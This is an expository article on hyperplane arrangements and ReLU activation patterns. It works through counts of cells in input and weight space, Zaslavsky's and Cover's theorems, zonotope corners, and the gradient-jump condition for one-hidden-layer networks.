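# Hyperplane arrangements and activation patterns in neural networks: counting and characterising the functions a network can represent

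## Hidden units as hyperplanes, in input space and in weight space

A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space. A hyperplane arrangement is a finite set of hyperplanes, together with the pieces into which they cut the space. Geometers counted these pieces in the nineteenth century. The same counts matter for neural networks because the rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of their standard building blocks, switches on or off exactly where its input crosses a hyperplane.

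A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the function's outputs on a set of known examples come close to the desired outputs. The same formula produces hyperplanes in both the space of inputs and the space of weights. Arrangements in input space help determine which functions a network of a given size can represent, while those in weight space help with finding good weights for given data.

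### The two-layer network

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers, feeds it to $m$ hidden units, and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)+c$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight vector of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias, $\alpha_j$ is its output weight, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is the width. The inner product $w_j\cdot x$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The ReLU, $\max(0,\cdot)$, returns a positive input unchanged and returns zero otherwise. Many papers describe this network as having "one hidden layer".

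Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, rewrote the ReLU as its own input multiplied by a switch $z_j(x)$, equal to 1 when $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,z_j(x)\,(w_j\cdot x+b_j)+c$$

All the nonlinearity is now in the switches. Switch $j$ flips where $w_j\cdot x+b_j=0$, which is a hyperplane if $w_j$ is not zero. The vector $w_j$ is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points to the side where the unit is on. Changing the bias shifts the hyperplane without rotating it.

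With $m$ units, each input has an activation pattern of $m$ bits. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy the same $m$ linear inequalities, so they form an intersection of half-spaces. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Half-spaces are convex, and so are their intersections. Each pattern that occurs off the hyperplanes therefore corresponds to a single convex piece, called a cell of the arrangement. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) explain in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* that a cell on the plus side of the first hyperplane, the minus side of the second and the plus side of the third has the pattern 101.

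Inside one cell the switches are constant, so the formula reduces to an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Its gradient is the sum of $\alpha_j w_j$ over the units that are on.

### Three lines and seven cells

Take $d=2$, write the input as $x=(s,t)$, and use three units:

- unit 1 has $w_1=(1,0)$ and $b_1=0$, and is on when $s>0$
- unit 2 has $w_2=(0,1)$ and $b_2=0$, and is on when $t>0$
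- unit 3 has $w_3=(1,1)$ and $b_3=-1$, and is on when $s+t>1$

The three boundary lines are in general position, which for lines in the plane means no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The output weights $\alpha=(1,1,-1)$ with $c=0$ give the following function.

| Pattern | Cell | $f(s,t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | $s>0,\ t>0,\ s+t<1$ (a triangle) | $s+t$ |
| 111 | $s>0,\ t>0,\ s+t>1$ | $1$ |
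| 011 | $s<0,\ s+t>1$ | $1-s$ |
| 010 | $s<0,\ t>0,\ s+t<1$ | $t$ |
| 101 | $t<0,\ s+t>1$ | $1-t$ |
| 100 | $s>0,\ t<0,\ s+t<1$ | $s$ |
| 000 | $s<0,\ t<0$ | $0$ |

Three bits allow eight strings, but only seven appear. The missing string is 001, which would require $s$ and $t$ to be negative and $s+t$ to be greater than 1. The missing string can differ for other weights, but for three lines in general position it is always the bitwise complement of the triangle's string, because a point with that pattern would have to lie beyond all three sides of the triangle at once.

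Pascanu and colleagues count the cells by drawing the lines one at a time. Two crossing lines make four cells. A third line meets each of the first two at a different point, so the crossings divide it into three segments, and each segment splits one old cell in two. That makes 4 + 3 = 7. (The same argument leads to a general formula for any number of hyperplanes in any dimension, the subject of the next section.)

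The seven affine functions in the table cannot be chosen independently. Specifying seven unrelated affine functions of two variables would take 21 numbers, but once the weights and biases of the three units are fixed, only four numbers remain to be chosen, $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_3$ and $c$. This is why Pascanu and colleagues treat the number of pieces as an upper bound on a model's flexibility.

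Nor must the function change from one cell to the next. If $\alpha_3$ were zero, the third line would still separate activation patterns, but the graph of $f$ would have no crease along it. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, note that one linear region can contain several activation regions for this reason. (An activation region is the set of inputs that share a pattern; a linear region is, roughly, a largest piece on which $f$ is a single affine function, though exact definitions differ.)

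Conventions differ for inputs exactly on a hyperplane. Hinz and van de Geer (2021), in *Deep ReLU Programming*, count a unit with input zero as off and say that the choice is arbitrary; other authors count it as on. The unit outputs zero either way, so the choice does not affect the function. It can affect the list of patterns, because a boundary point may produce a pattern that no cell has. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by admitting only the patterns found in the interiors of full-dimensional cells, which is equivalent to counting cells.

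### Exchanging the data and the weights

So far the weights were fixed and the input varied. Because $w\cdot x$ is symmetric in $w$ and $x$, we can instead fix $n$ training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and vary the weight vector $u$ of a single unit, which for now has no bias. The unit is on at $x_i$ when $x_i\cdot u>0$. The weight vectors with $x_i\cdot u=0$ form a hyperplane in weight space, perpendicular to $x_i$. Together, the hyperplanes for the $n$ data points cut weight space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one activation pattern of the unit over the data, with one bit for each training point. In input space, a pattern instead records the states of many units at one input.

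These hyperplanes all pass through the origin, since $u=0$ satisfies every equation, so the arrangement is called central. Its cells are cones, meaning that each cell contains every positive multiple of each of its points, because multiplying $u$ by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any $x_i\cdot u$.

This picture predates the ReLU. In their 1967 paper *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron represented each vector in a set by the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to it. These hyperplanes divide the space into cones, and each cone is the set of solutions $u$ to a system of inequalities that fixes the sign of the inner product of $u$ with each vector. Only some sign patterns have a solution. Cover and Efron also gave the equivalent statement about the data, that hyperplanes through the origin can separate the vectors into two groups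 in only some of the possible ways.

For example, take three data points in the plane, $x_1=(1,0)$, $x_2=(0,1)$ and $x_3=(1,1)$, and a unit with weights $u=(u_1,u_2)$. The points correspond to the lines $u_1=0$, $u_2=0$ and $u_1+u_2=0$ in weight space. As $u$ moves once around the origin, the unit passes through six activation patterns.

| Pattern on $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | Cone of weight vectors | Outputs of the unit on $x_1,x_2,x_3$ |
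|---|---|---|
| 111 | $u_1>0,\ u_2>0$ | $u_1,\ u_2,\ u_1+u_2$ |
| 011 | $u_1<0,\ u_1+u_2>0$ | $0,\ u_2,\ u_1+u_2$ |
| 010 | $u_2>0,\ u_1+u_2<0$ | $0,\ u_2,\ 0$ |
| 000 | $u_1<0,\ u_2<0$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ |
| 100 | $u_1>0,\ u_1+u_2<0$ | $u_1,\ 0,\ 0$ |
| 101 | $u_2<0,\ u_1+u_2>0$ | $u_1,\ 0,\ u_1+u_2$ |

The strings 001 and 110 are missing. Because $x_3=x_1+x_2$, the unit's input at $x_3$ is the sum of its inputs at $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two numbers with the same sign cannot add up to a number with the opposite sign.

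The data points here have the same coordinates as the weight vectors $w_1,w_2,w_3$ of the seven-cell example, so the two drawings differ only because of the bias of $-1$ in unit 3. If that bias were zero, the third line would pass through the origin, the triangle 110 would disappear, and six cones would remain. In a network without biases, the hidden units produce a central arrangement in input space too.

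Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, introduce patterns with a drawing of this kind, three lines and six regions, and store each pattern as a matrix. Stack the data points as the rows of an $n\times d$ data matrix $X$, so that $Xu$ lists the unit's inputs on all the data. The pattern matrix $D$ is the diagonal matrix with the pattern's bits on its diagonal; for 101 it is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0,1)$. For every $u$ with that pattern,

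$$\max(0,Xu)=DXu$$

so the outputs of the unit on the data are linear in its weights, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The weight vectors for which this pattern holds make up its pattern cone. Up to the treatment of its boundary, the cone is the set where $(2D-I)Xu\ge 0$, with $I$ the identity matrix. This is a compact way to write one inequality for each data point, since $2D-I$ has $+1$ where the unit is on and $-1$ where it is off.

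The number $P$ of patterns depends on how the data lie. Zeger and Pilanci (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, use the points $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$. The first two lie on one ray from the origin, so they define the same line in weight space, and no unit without a bias can be on at one and off at the other. Two distinct lines leave four cones. (Zeger and Pilanci list three patterns, because they leave out the one in which the unit is off everywhere.)

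The number of patterns also depends on the rank $r$ of $X$, which is the largest number of data points that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The part of $u$ perpendicular to every data point does not affect any product $x_i\cdot u$, so the pattern depends only on the part of $u$ in the $r$-dimensional span of the data. The points $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ are three-dimensional but have rank 2, and they give the same six patterns as before.

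Each of the $m$ units in a layer has its own weight vector and its own copy of weight space. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) points out that the data alone determine the hyperplanes in each copy, so every copy has the same arrangement. The units' patterns can vary independently, so a layer has $P^m$ combined patterns. For the three points in the table, two units have $6^2 = 36$ combined patterns.

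### Biases

Appending a constant 1 to every input and the bias to every weight vector reduces the case with a bias to the case without one. The sum $w\cdot x+b$ becomes the inner product $(w,b)\cdot(x,1)$ in $d+1$ dimensions. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) uses this larger weight space, in which the hyperplane of a data point $x$ consists of all pairs $(w,b)$ whose boundary in input space passes through $x$. When the weights cross this hyperplane, the unit's boundary moves across $x$ and the unit's activation bit for $x$ flips.

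Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small example that can be drawn in the plane. The inputs are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the single hidden unit has weight $a$ and bias $b$ (written $c$ in the paper). Appending the constant 1 to each input gives $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, so the lines in the $(a,b)$ plane are $b=0$, $a+b=0$ and $2a+b=0$. These lines divide the plane into six cones, with the activation patterns 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. The patterns 010 and 101 cannot occur, because the unit switches at most once along the number line. Without the bias there are only two cells, $a>0$ and $a<0$.

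The extra coordinate has different effects in the two spaces. In weight space the bias can take any value, so every cone of the larger arrangement corresponds to a pattern the unit can produce. The three data points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ become linearly independent once a 1 is appended, so a unit with a bias can produce all eight patterns on them. In input space the extra coordinate always equals 1, so the network's cells are the cross-section of a central arrangement at height 1. In the seven-cell example, the three units define three planes through the origin that divide three-dimensional space into eight cones. Seven of these cones intersect the plane at height 1. The eighth, with pattern 001, lies entirely below height 0, so it contains no inputs.

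### Which questions use which partition

Work on expressive power, the range of functions that an architecture can represent, uses the partition of input space. There the number of cells limits how many affine pieces a function can have, and one can ask how that number grows with width or with further layers. (A unit in a later layer switches along a bent hyperplane, because its input is itself only piecewise affine.)

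The partition of weight space is the relevant one for training, because the data are fixed and the weights change. It is also used in the older problem of counting the ways a unit can label a set of points. Liang and colleagues worked in weight space because the data divide it into cones in any dimension. An earlier proof about trained networks with a single input variable had relied on the intervals between neighbouring training points, which have no simple counterpart in higher-dimensional input space.

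Inputs and weights are less interchangeable in a whole network than in a single unit. When the activation pattern is fixed, the output is affine in the input, but it contains products of weights such as $\alpha_j w_j$. Alexandr and Montúfar describe it as multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each layer's parameters when those of the other layers are held fixed. Fixing the patterns therefore removes the on/off switching of units from the training problem but leaves the products, which a further step must remove before the problem becomes convex.

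## How many cells an arrangement has

The number of cells depends on the number of hyperplanes, the dimension, and any coincidences among the hyperplanes, such as two being parallel. When there are no coincidences, an exact formula gives the number of cells. Jakob Steiner proved it for lines in the plane and planes in space in 1826, in *Einige Gesetze über die Theilung der Ebene und des Raumes* ("Some laws on the division of the plane and of space"). Ludwig Schläfli later extended it to any dimension, in work not published until 1901. *Binary binomial equivalence via hyperplane arrangements* (2026) credits the formula to both.

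### Adding one hyperplane at a time

We counted seven cells in the previous section by drawing three lines in turn, and the same argument works in any dimension. Suppose $N-1$ hyperplanes are in place and we add another, $H$. The older hyperplanes cut $H$ into pieces, each of which lies inside one old cell and splits it in two. No old cell contains two of the pieces, because each cell is convex, so its intersection with $H$ is a single convex set. The number of cells therefore grows by the number of pieces on $H$. Stanley (2006), in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, proves this for every arrangement, with or without coincidences.

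In $d$ dimensions, general position means that any $p\le d$ of the hyperplanes meet in a flat set of dimension $d-p$, and that no $d+1$ of them share a point. The older hyperplanes then meet $H$ in $N-1$ smaller hyperplanes, which are in general position within the $(d-1)$-dimensional space $H$. If $R(N,d)$ is the number of cells, then

$$R(N,d)=R(N-1,d)+R(N-1,d-1)$$

The starting values are $R(0,d)=1$, since an uncut space is one cell, and $R(N,0)=1$, since nothing can divide a single point. A fourth line in the plane meets the other three in three points, which divide it into four pieces, so the number of cells rises from 7 to 11. A fourth plane in three-dimensional space meets the other three in three lines, which divide it into seven pieces, so the count rises from 8 to 15.

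The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients, where $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $N$ and equals zero when $k>N$:

$$R(N,d)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N}{k}$$

We can check the formula by substituting it into the right-hand side of the recursion and collecting the terms in pairs $\binom{N-1}{k}+\binom{N-1}{k-1}$. Each pair equals $\binom{N}{k}$ by Pascal's rule, which gives the formula for $N$ hyperplanes. The starting values also agree.

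In general position, any $k\le d$ hyperplanes have exactly one common intersection, so the $k$-th term counts the intersections of $k$ hyperplanes. The sum therefore counts the intersections of every dimension, including the whole space as the intersection of no hyperplanes. For lines in the plane, the number of cells is the number of crossing points plus the number of lines plus one.

Schläfli also counted the bounded cells, those that do not stretch to infinity, and found $\binom{N-1}{d}$ of them. Three lines therefore enclose one triangle, and ten lines form 56 cells, of which 36 are bounded. Imaoka (1999), in *Counting the Number of Bounded Domains Separated by Hyperplanes*, calls Schläfli's proof "implicit and intuitive" and examines how it depends on general position.

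### Hyperplanes through the origin

The hyperplanes of a central arrangement all share the origin, so they cannot satisfy the definition above once there are more than $d$ of them. The corresponding condition is that any $d$ of their perpendicular vectors are linearly independent. (If there are fewer than $d$ hyperplanes, all the vectors must be independent.) The argument about adding a hyperplane still applies, and the older hyperplanes now cut $H$ in a central arrangement. With $R_0(N,d)$ for the number of cells,

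$$R_0(N,d)=R_0(N-1,d)+R_0(N-1,d-1)$$

The starting values are different. One hyperplane makes two cells, so $R_0(1,d)=2$. On a line, the only hyperplane through the origin is the origin itself, so $R_0(N,1)=2$ for every $N$. The solution is

$$R_0(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}=2\,R(N-1,d-1)$$

A geometric argument explains the factor of 2 and the lower dimension. Let $H$ be one of the hyperplanes. Each cone on the positive side of $H$ has an opposite cone on the negative side, so the total is twice the number on the positive side. A flat sheet parallel to $H$ on the positive side meets every cone there, because a cone contains all positive multiples of its points. The other $N-1$ hyperplanes cut this $(d-1)$-dimensional sheet in general position, so they divide it into $R(N-1,d-1)$ cells.

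Stanley describes the reverse construction, which turns an arrangement in $d$ dimensions into a central one in $d+1$ dimensions with twice as many cells. In the seven-cell example, the central arrangement consists of the three planes from the previous section and the plane at height 0. These four planes divide space into 14 cones, seven above height 0 and seven below.

### When the count falls behind $2^N$

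Each cell in an arrangement of $N$ hyperplanes has a different $N$-bit pattern, so there are at most $2^N$ cells. The table compares this bound with the two formulas. "General" means the hyperplanes are in general position, and "central" means they all pass through the origin but are otherwise in general position.

| $N$ | $2^N$ | General, $d=2$ | Central, $d=2$ | General, $d=3$ | Central, $d=3$ | Central, $d=10$ |
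|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 10 | 26 | 22 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 20 | 176 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 40 | 1,351 | 382 | 524,288 |
| 100 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 5,051 | 200 | 166,751 | 9,902 | about $3.8\times10^{12}$ |

When $N\le d$, every pattern occurs. The weight vectors of the $N$ units are then linearly independent, so for any list of values, some input gives the units those values, and the same holds for any list of signs. The sum then includes every binomial coefficient in row $N$ of Pascal's triangle, so it equals $2^N$, the number of possible patterns.

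With $d+1$ hyperplanes, an arrangement in general position misses one pattern and a central one misses two, as in the examples with seven cells and six cones. As more hyperplanes are added, the number of bit strings grows much faster than the number of cells. For fixed $d$ and large $N$, the number of cells is close to $N^d/d!$ in general position and to $2N^{d-1}/(d-1)!$ in the central case. Doubling the number of lines in general position in the plane therefore roughly quadruples the number of cells but squares the number of bit strings.

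Dimension matters so much in what follows because, when it is fixed, the number of cells grows only polynomially with the number of units, while the number of conceivable activation patterns grows exponentially. A layer of 100 ReLU units has more than $10^{30}$ conceivable patterns, but on two-dimensional inputs at most 5,051 of them correspond to cells.

### The rank of the data

For a single unit without a bias, the $n$ training points give $n$ hyperplanes through the origin of weight space. If every set of $d$ points is linearly independent, the number of activation patterns is $P=R_0(n,d)$. Real data often lie in a subspace of smaller dimension $r$, the rank of the data matrix, and $r$ then replaces $d$ in the formula.

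We saw in the previous section that only the part of the weight vector in the span of the data affects the pattern. In Stanley's geometric version, we can restrict the arrangement to that span without losing or merging any cells, then recover the original arrangement by extending each cell in the remaining $d-r$ directions.

Coincidences within the span can only lower the count, because they leave fewer pieces on some hyperplane as we add it. This gives the bound that Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, use to estimate the size of their convex training problem:

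$$P\;\le\;R_0(n,r)\;\le\;2r\,\bigl(e(n-1)/r\bigr)^{r}$$

The middle term is the central formula with $r$ in place of $d$, which is twice the sum of $\binom{n-1}{k}$ for $k$ up to $r-1$, and $e\approx2.718$. The simpler expression on the right follows from a short calculation. Write $M=n-1$ and suppose $r\le M$. Multiplying the term $\binom{M}{k}$ by $(M/r)^{r-k}$, which is at least 1 for $k\le r$, gives

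$$\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{M}{k}\le\left(\frac{M}{r}\right)^r\sum_{k=0}^{M}\binom{M}{k}\left(\frac{r}{M}\right)^k=\left(\frac{M}{r}\right)^r\left(1+\frac{r}{M}\right)^M\le\left(\frac{eM}{r}\right)^r$$

The equality follows from the binomial theorem, and the last step uses $1+x\le e^x$. The calculation gives a slightly better bound, without the extra factor of $r$.

The simple expression shows that $P$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$ when the rank is fixed. When the rank grows with $n$, the number of patterns can be exponential. The expression is a poor estimate of $P$, however. For $n=10$ and $r=2$ it gives about 599, while the exact maximum is 20. For $n=10$ and $r=3$ it gives about 3,254, more than the 1,024 bit strings that exist. For $n=1{,}000$ and $r=3$ it gives about 4.5 billion, while the exact maximum is 999,002.

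A low rank can greatly reduce the number of cells for convolutional networks. A convolutional unit applies one small set of weights, a filter, to many patches of an image. In *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020), the data matrix for such a unit has one row for each patch of each image and one column for each weight of the filter. With $n$ images and $K$ patches per image, the matrix has $nK$ rows, but its rank is at most the number of weights in the filter.

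On 1,000 linearly independent greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel can produce all $2^{1000}$ patterns, about $10^{301}$. A 3 by 3 filter is applied to 900 patches in each image, so its patterns are 900,000 bits long, but the formula with $r=9$ gives at most about $2\times10^{43}$ of them. This is far smaller but still much too large to list, because the bound is a polynomial of degree eight in the total number of patches.

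### Parallel and concurrent hyperplanes

Two units with the same weight vector and different biases switch along parallel hyperplanes, and repeated or related data points produce coincidences in weight space. In these cases the formulas above give only upper bounds. Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 theorem, which Stanley calls perhaps the first major theorem of the subject, gives the exact count for any arrangement.

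Zaslavsky's formula needs a list of the flats, meaning all the nonempty intersections of hyperplanes in the arrangement, with the whole space included. Each flat $F$ receives a whole number $\mu(F)$, its Möbius value. The whole space has $\mu=1$. For any other flat, $\mu(F)$ is minus the sum of the values of all the larger flats that contain $F$. The characteristic polynomial collects these values by dimension:

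$$\chi(q)=\sum_F\mu(F)\,q^{\dim F}$$

By the theorem, the number of cells is $(-1)^d\chi(-1)$. If the hyperplanes' normal vectors span the whole space, the number of bounded cells is $(-1)^d\chi(1)$.

One of Stanley's examples has four lines, two of them parallel and three passing through one point. In coordinates $(s,t)$, we can take these to be $t=0$, $t=1$, $s=0$ and $s=t$.

| Flat | Dimension | Möbius value |
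|---|---|---|
| The whole plane | 2 | $1$ |
| Each of the four lines | 1 | $-1$ |
| The point $(0,0)$, on three lines | 0 | $-(1-3)=2$ |
| The point $(0,1)$, on two lines | 0 | $-(1-2)=1$ |
| The point $(1,1)$, on two lines | 0 | $-(1-2)=1$ |

The polynomial is $\chi(q)=q^2-4q+4$. Since $\chi(-1)=9$ and $\chi(1)=1$, there are nine cells, and one of them is bounded. The bounded cell is the triangle whose corners are the three points.

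Adding the lines one at a time gives the same count. The two parallel lines make three cells. The line $s=0$ crosses both and adds three more. The line $s=t$ crosses $t=0$ and $s=0$ at the same point and $t=1$ at another. These two points divide it into three segments, each of which adds a cell, bringing the total to nine.

The four lines would have made 11 cells in general position. The parallel pair removes one cell because those two lines never cross. The triple point removes another because its Möbius value is 2, while three separate crossings would have contributed 3. *Face counting* (2024) gives the general corrections to the usual formula for lines in the plane. A point on $k$ lines reduces the count by $\binom{k-1}{2}$, and a family of $l$ parallel lines reduces it by $\binom{l}{2}$.

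The proof of the theorem again adds a hyperplane $H$ to an arrangement. If $\chi'$ is the polynomial before $H$ is added and $\chi''$ is the polynomial of the smaller arrangement on $H$, then the new polynomial is $\chi=\chi'-\chi''$. Setting $q=-1$ and multiplying by $(-1)^d$ turns the minus into a plus, because $H$ has one dimension fewer. So $(-1)^d\chi(-1)$ satisfies the same recursion as the number of cells. Both equal 1 when there are no hyperplanes, so they agree for every arrangement.

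The number of patterns can be simple to count when the data are structured. Let a unit have four weights $u_1,\dots,u_4$, and let the data be the six vectors with a $1$ in position $i$, a $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, for $i<j$. The unit is on at such a point exactly when $u_i>u_j$, so each order of the four weights gives a different pattern, and there are $4!=24$ patterns in total. The data have rank 3, and six vectors of rank 3 would give 32 patterns if every three of them were linearly independent.

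The list of flats determines the number of cells but not their shapes. Stanley draws two arrangements of four lines with the same pattern of intersections. Both have ten cells, two of them bounded. In one, the bounded cells are a triangle and a quadrilateral, and in the other both are triangles. For large arrangements the list of flats is very long, and counting the cells exactly is computationally hard in general.

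### Cover's theorem

A linear classifier without a bias labels a point $x$ plus if $w\cdot x>0$ and minus if $w\cdot x<0$. This is the on/off rule of a ReLU unit, so the labelings that a linear classifier can give to $n$ points are exactly the activation patterns of one unit on those points. The function-counting theorem, which Thomas Cover published in 1965, concerns $n$ points in $d$ dimensions such that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. Of the $2^n$ ways to label them, a linear classifier without a bias can produce exactly

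$$R_0(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, Cover (1964) credits Robert Winder and several others with applying Schläfli's count to separable labelings earlier. He then adds a proof that works directly with the points.

Suppose a weight vector $w$ labels the first $n$ points, and we add a point $x_{n+1}$. If some weight vector that gives the old labels also satisfies $w\cdot x_{n+1}=0$, turning it slightly one way or the other puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise, it extends in only one way. The weight vectors with $w\cdot x_{n+1}=0$ form a space of dimension $d-1$ and produce $R_0(n,d-1)$ labelings of the old points. The total for $n+1$ points is therefore $R_0(n,d)+R_0(n,d-1)$, the same recursion as before. Orhan (2014) gives the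 full derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

Each labeling that extends in two ways corresponds to a cone in weight space that the new hyperplane cuts. In *On Partitions of N Points* (1968), Watson used this kind of duality and Schläfli's count of regions to derive the number of ways to divide points with hyperplanes.

At $n=2d$, a linear classifier can produce exactly half of all labelings. The formula becomes

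$$R_0(2d,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{2d-1}{k}$$

Row $2d-1$ of Pascal's triangle has $2d$ entries, which add up to $2^{2d-1}$. The row is symmetric, so its first $d$ entries add up to half of this, $2^{2d-2}$. Doubling that sum gives $2^{2d-1}$, half of $2^{2d}$. For $d = 10$ this is 524,288, the table's entry for 20 points in ten dimensions.

The share of achievable labelings equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin, which is $1/2$ when $n=2d$. As $d$ grows, the drop from nearly all labelings to nearly none becomes sharper around this point. In ten dimensions, a linear classifier can produce 85% of the labelings of 16 points and 20% of those of 24 points. In 100 dimensions, it can produce over 99.9% of the labelings of 160 points and about 0.5% of those of 240.

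When points with random labels arrive one at a time, the number that a linear classifier with $d$ weights can fit before it first fails has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get $d$ heads, with a mean of $2d$. Cover therefore took the classifier's capacity to be two patterns per weight, which agrees with earlier experiments. A unit with a bias has one more weight, so $d+1$ replaces $d$, provided the points are still in general position after we append a 1 to each.

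The recursion also measures how far a set of labels determines the label of a new point. If the new hyperplane cuts a cone, both labels for the new point are consistent with the old ones. With 20 points in ten dimensions, both are consistent for 65% of the achievable labelings, and with 100 points for about 10%. Cover concluded that a linear classifier needs many training patterns before its answer to a new one is unambiguous. The calculation gives equal weight to every achievable labeling. Cover notes that it doesn't account for the fact that real categories tend to form clusters and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between them.

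The theorem requires the points to be in general position. The corners of a cube, which are the inputs of Boolean functions, are not in general position, so the formula gives only an upper bound for them.

*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* repeats a related 1962 result of J. G. Wendel's, in which the probability is over the data instead of the labels. If $n$ random points come from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about the origin, the probability that they all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin is $R_0(n,d)/2^n$. This is also the probability that some choice of weights turns on a ReLU unit without a bias at every data point.

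### Cells as corners of a zonotope

The activation patterns of a unit also correspond to the corners of a convex solid. Given data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, consider all the sums

$$\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\cdots+\lambda_nx_n,\qquad 0\le\lambda_i\le1$$

These sums fill a solid called a zonotope, which is the image of an $n$-dimensional cube under a linear map, like a shadow of the cube. The cube's corners are the bit strings of length $n$. The map sends some of them to corners of the zonotope and others elsewhere in it.

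Each weight vector $u$ that lies on none of the hyperplanes gives a corner of the zonotope, namely the point farthest in the direction of $u$. This point maximises $\sum_i\lambda_i(x_i\cdot u)$ over values of $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. The maximum is reached only when $\lambda_i=1$ wherever $x_i\cdot u$ is positive and $\lambda_i=0$ wherever it is negative. Because this choice is unique, the farthest point is a corner. The values $\lambda_i$ are the activation pattern of $u$, so the corner is the sum of the data points at which the unit is on.

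Every weight vector in the same cone leads to the same corner. Two different cones cannot share a corner, because then two different choices of $\lambda$ would both attain the maximum. Each corner of the zonotope is the farthest point for an open set of directions, and some of these directions avoid the hyperplanes, so every corner comes from some cone. The cells of the central arrangement therefore match the corners of the zonotope one to one.

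For the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ from the previous section, the zonotope is a hexagon.

| Pattern | Sum of the active points |
|---|---|
| 111 | $(2,2)$ |
| 011 | $(1,2)$ |
| 010 | $(0,1)$ |
| 000 | $(0,0)$ |
| 100 | $(1,0)$ |
| 101 | $(2,1)$ |

The two patterns that no weight vector can produce, 001 and 110, both give $(1,1)$, the centre of the hexagon. Finding activation patterns thus amounts to finding corners of a zonotope. Ergen and Pilanci (2023) use this link to analyse random sampling of patterns.

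Without coincidences, neighbouring corners correspond to patterns that differ in one bit. Moving along an edge of the zonotope adds or removes one data point from the sum, while the weight vector crosses that point's hyperplane. The number of edges at a corner is then the number of patterns a unit can reach from its current cone with a single flip. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* contains a formula for the average over all cones:

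$$\frac{2n\,R_0(n-1,d-1)}{R_0(n,d)}$$

The numerator counts each piece of the $n$ hyperplanes twice because every piece borders two cones. As $n$ grows, the average number of walls per cone approaches $2(d-1)$. With 100 data points in ten dimensions, the average is about 18, so when a unit's weight vector leaves an average cone, only about 18 of the pattern's 100 bits can be the first to flip.

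## Which piecewise linear functions one hidden layer can represent

The number of cells limits how many affine pieces a network's function can have, but those pieces can't be chosen freely. Most collections of affine pieces don't fit together into a function that one hidden layer can represent. Whether they do depends on a condition relating neighbouring pieces.

### The jump condition

Move an input across the hyperplane of unit $k$, from the off side to the on side, at a point that lies on no other unit's hyperplane. Only switch $k$ flips. The gradient is the sum of $\alpha_jw_j$ over the active units, so it gains exactly one term:

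$$\nabla f_{\text{on}}-\nabla f_{\text{off}}=\alpha_kw_k$$

The right-hand side does not depend on where the input crosses or on which other units are on, so the gradient jumps by the same vector everywhere along the hyperplane. In the seven-cell example, unit 3 has $\alpha_3w_3=(-1,-1)$, and its line separates three pairs of cells.

| Crossing | $f$ before | $f$ after | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
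| 110 to 111 | $s+t$ | $1$ | $(-1,-1)$ |
| 010 to 011 | $t$ | $1-s$ | $(-1,-1)$ |
| 100 to 101 | $s$ | $1-t$ | $(-1,-1)$ |

In any continuous piecewise linear function, the jump in gradient across a wall is perpendicular to the wall, because the affine functions on either side agree along it. The size of the jump can vary from wall to wall. But with one hidden layer, it must stay the same along the whole hyperplane. If several units share a hyperplane, their jumps add up, and the sum is still constant.

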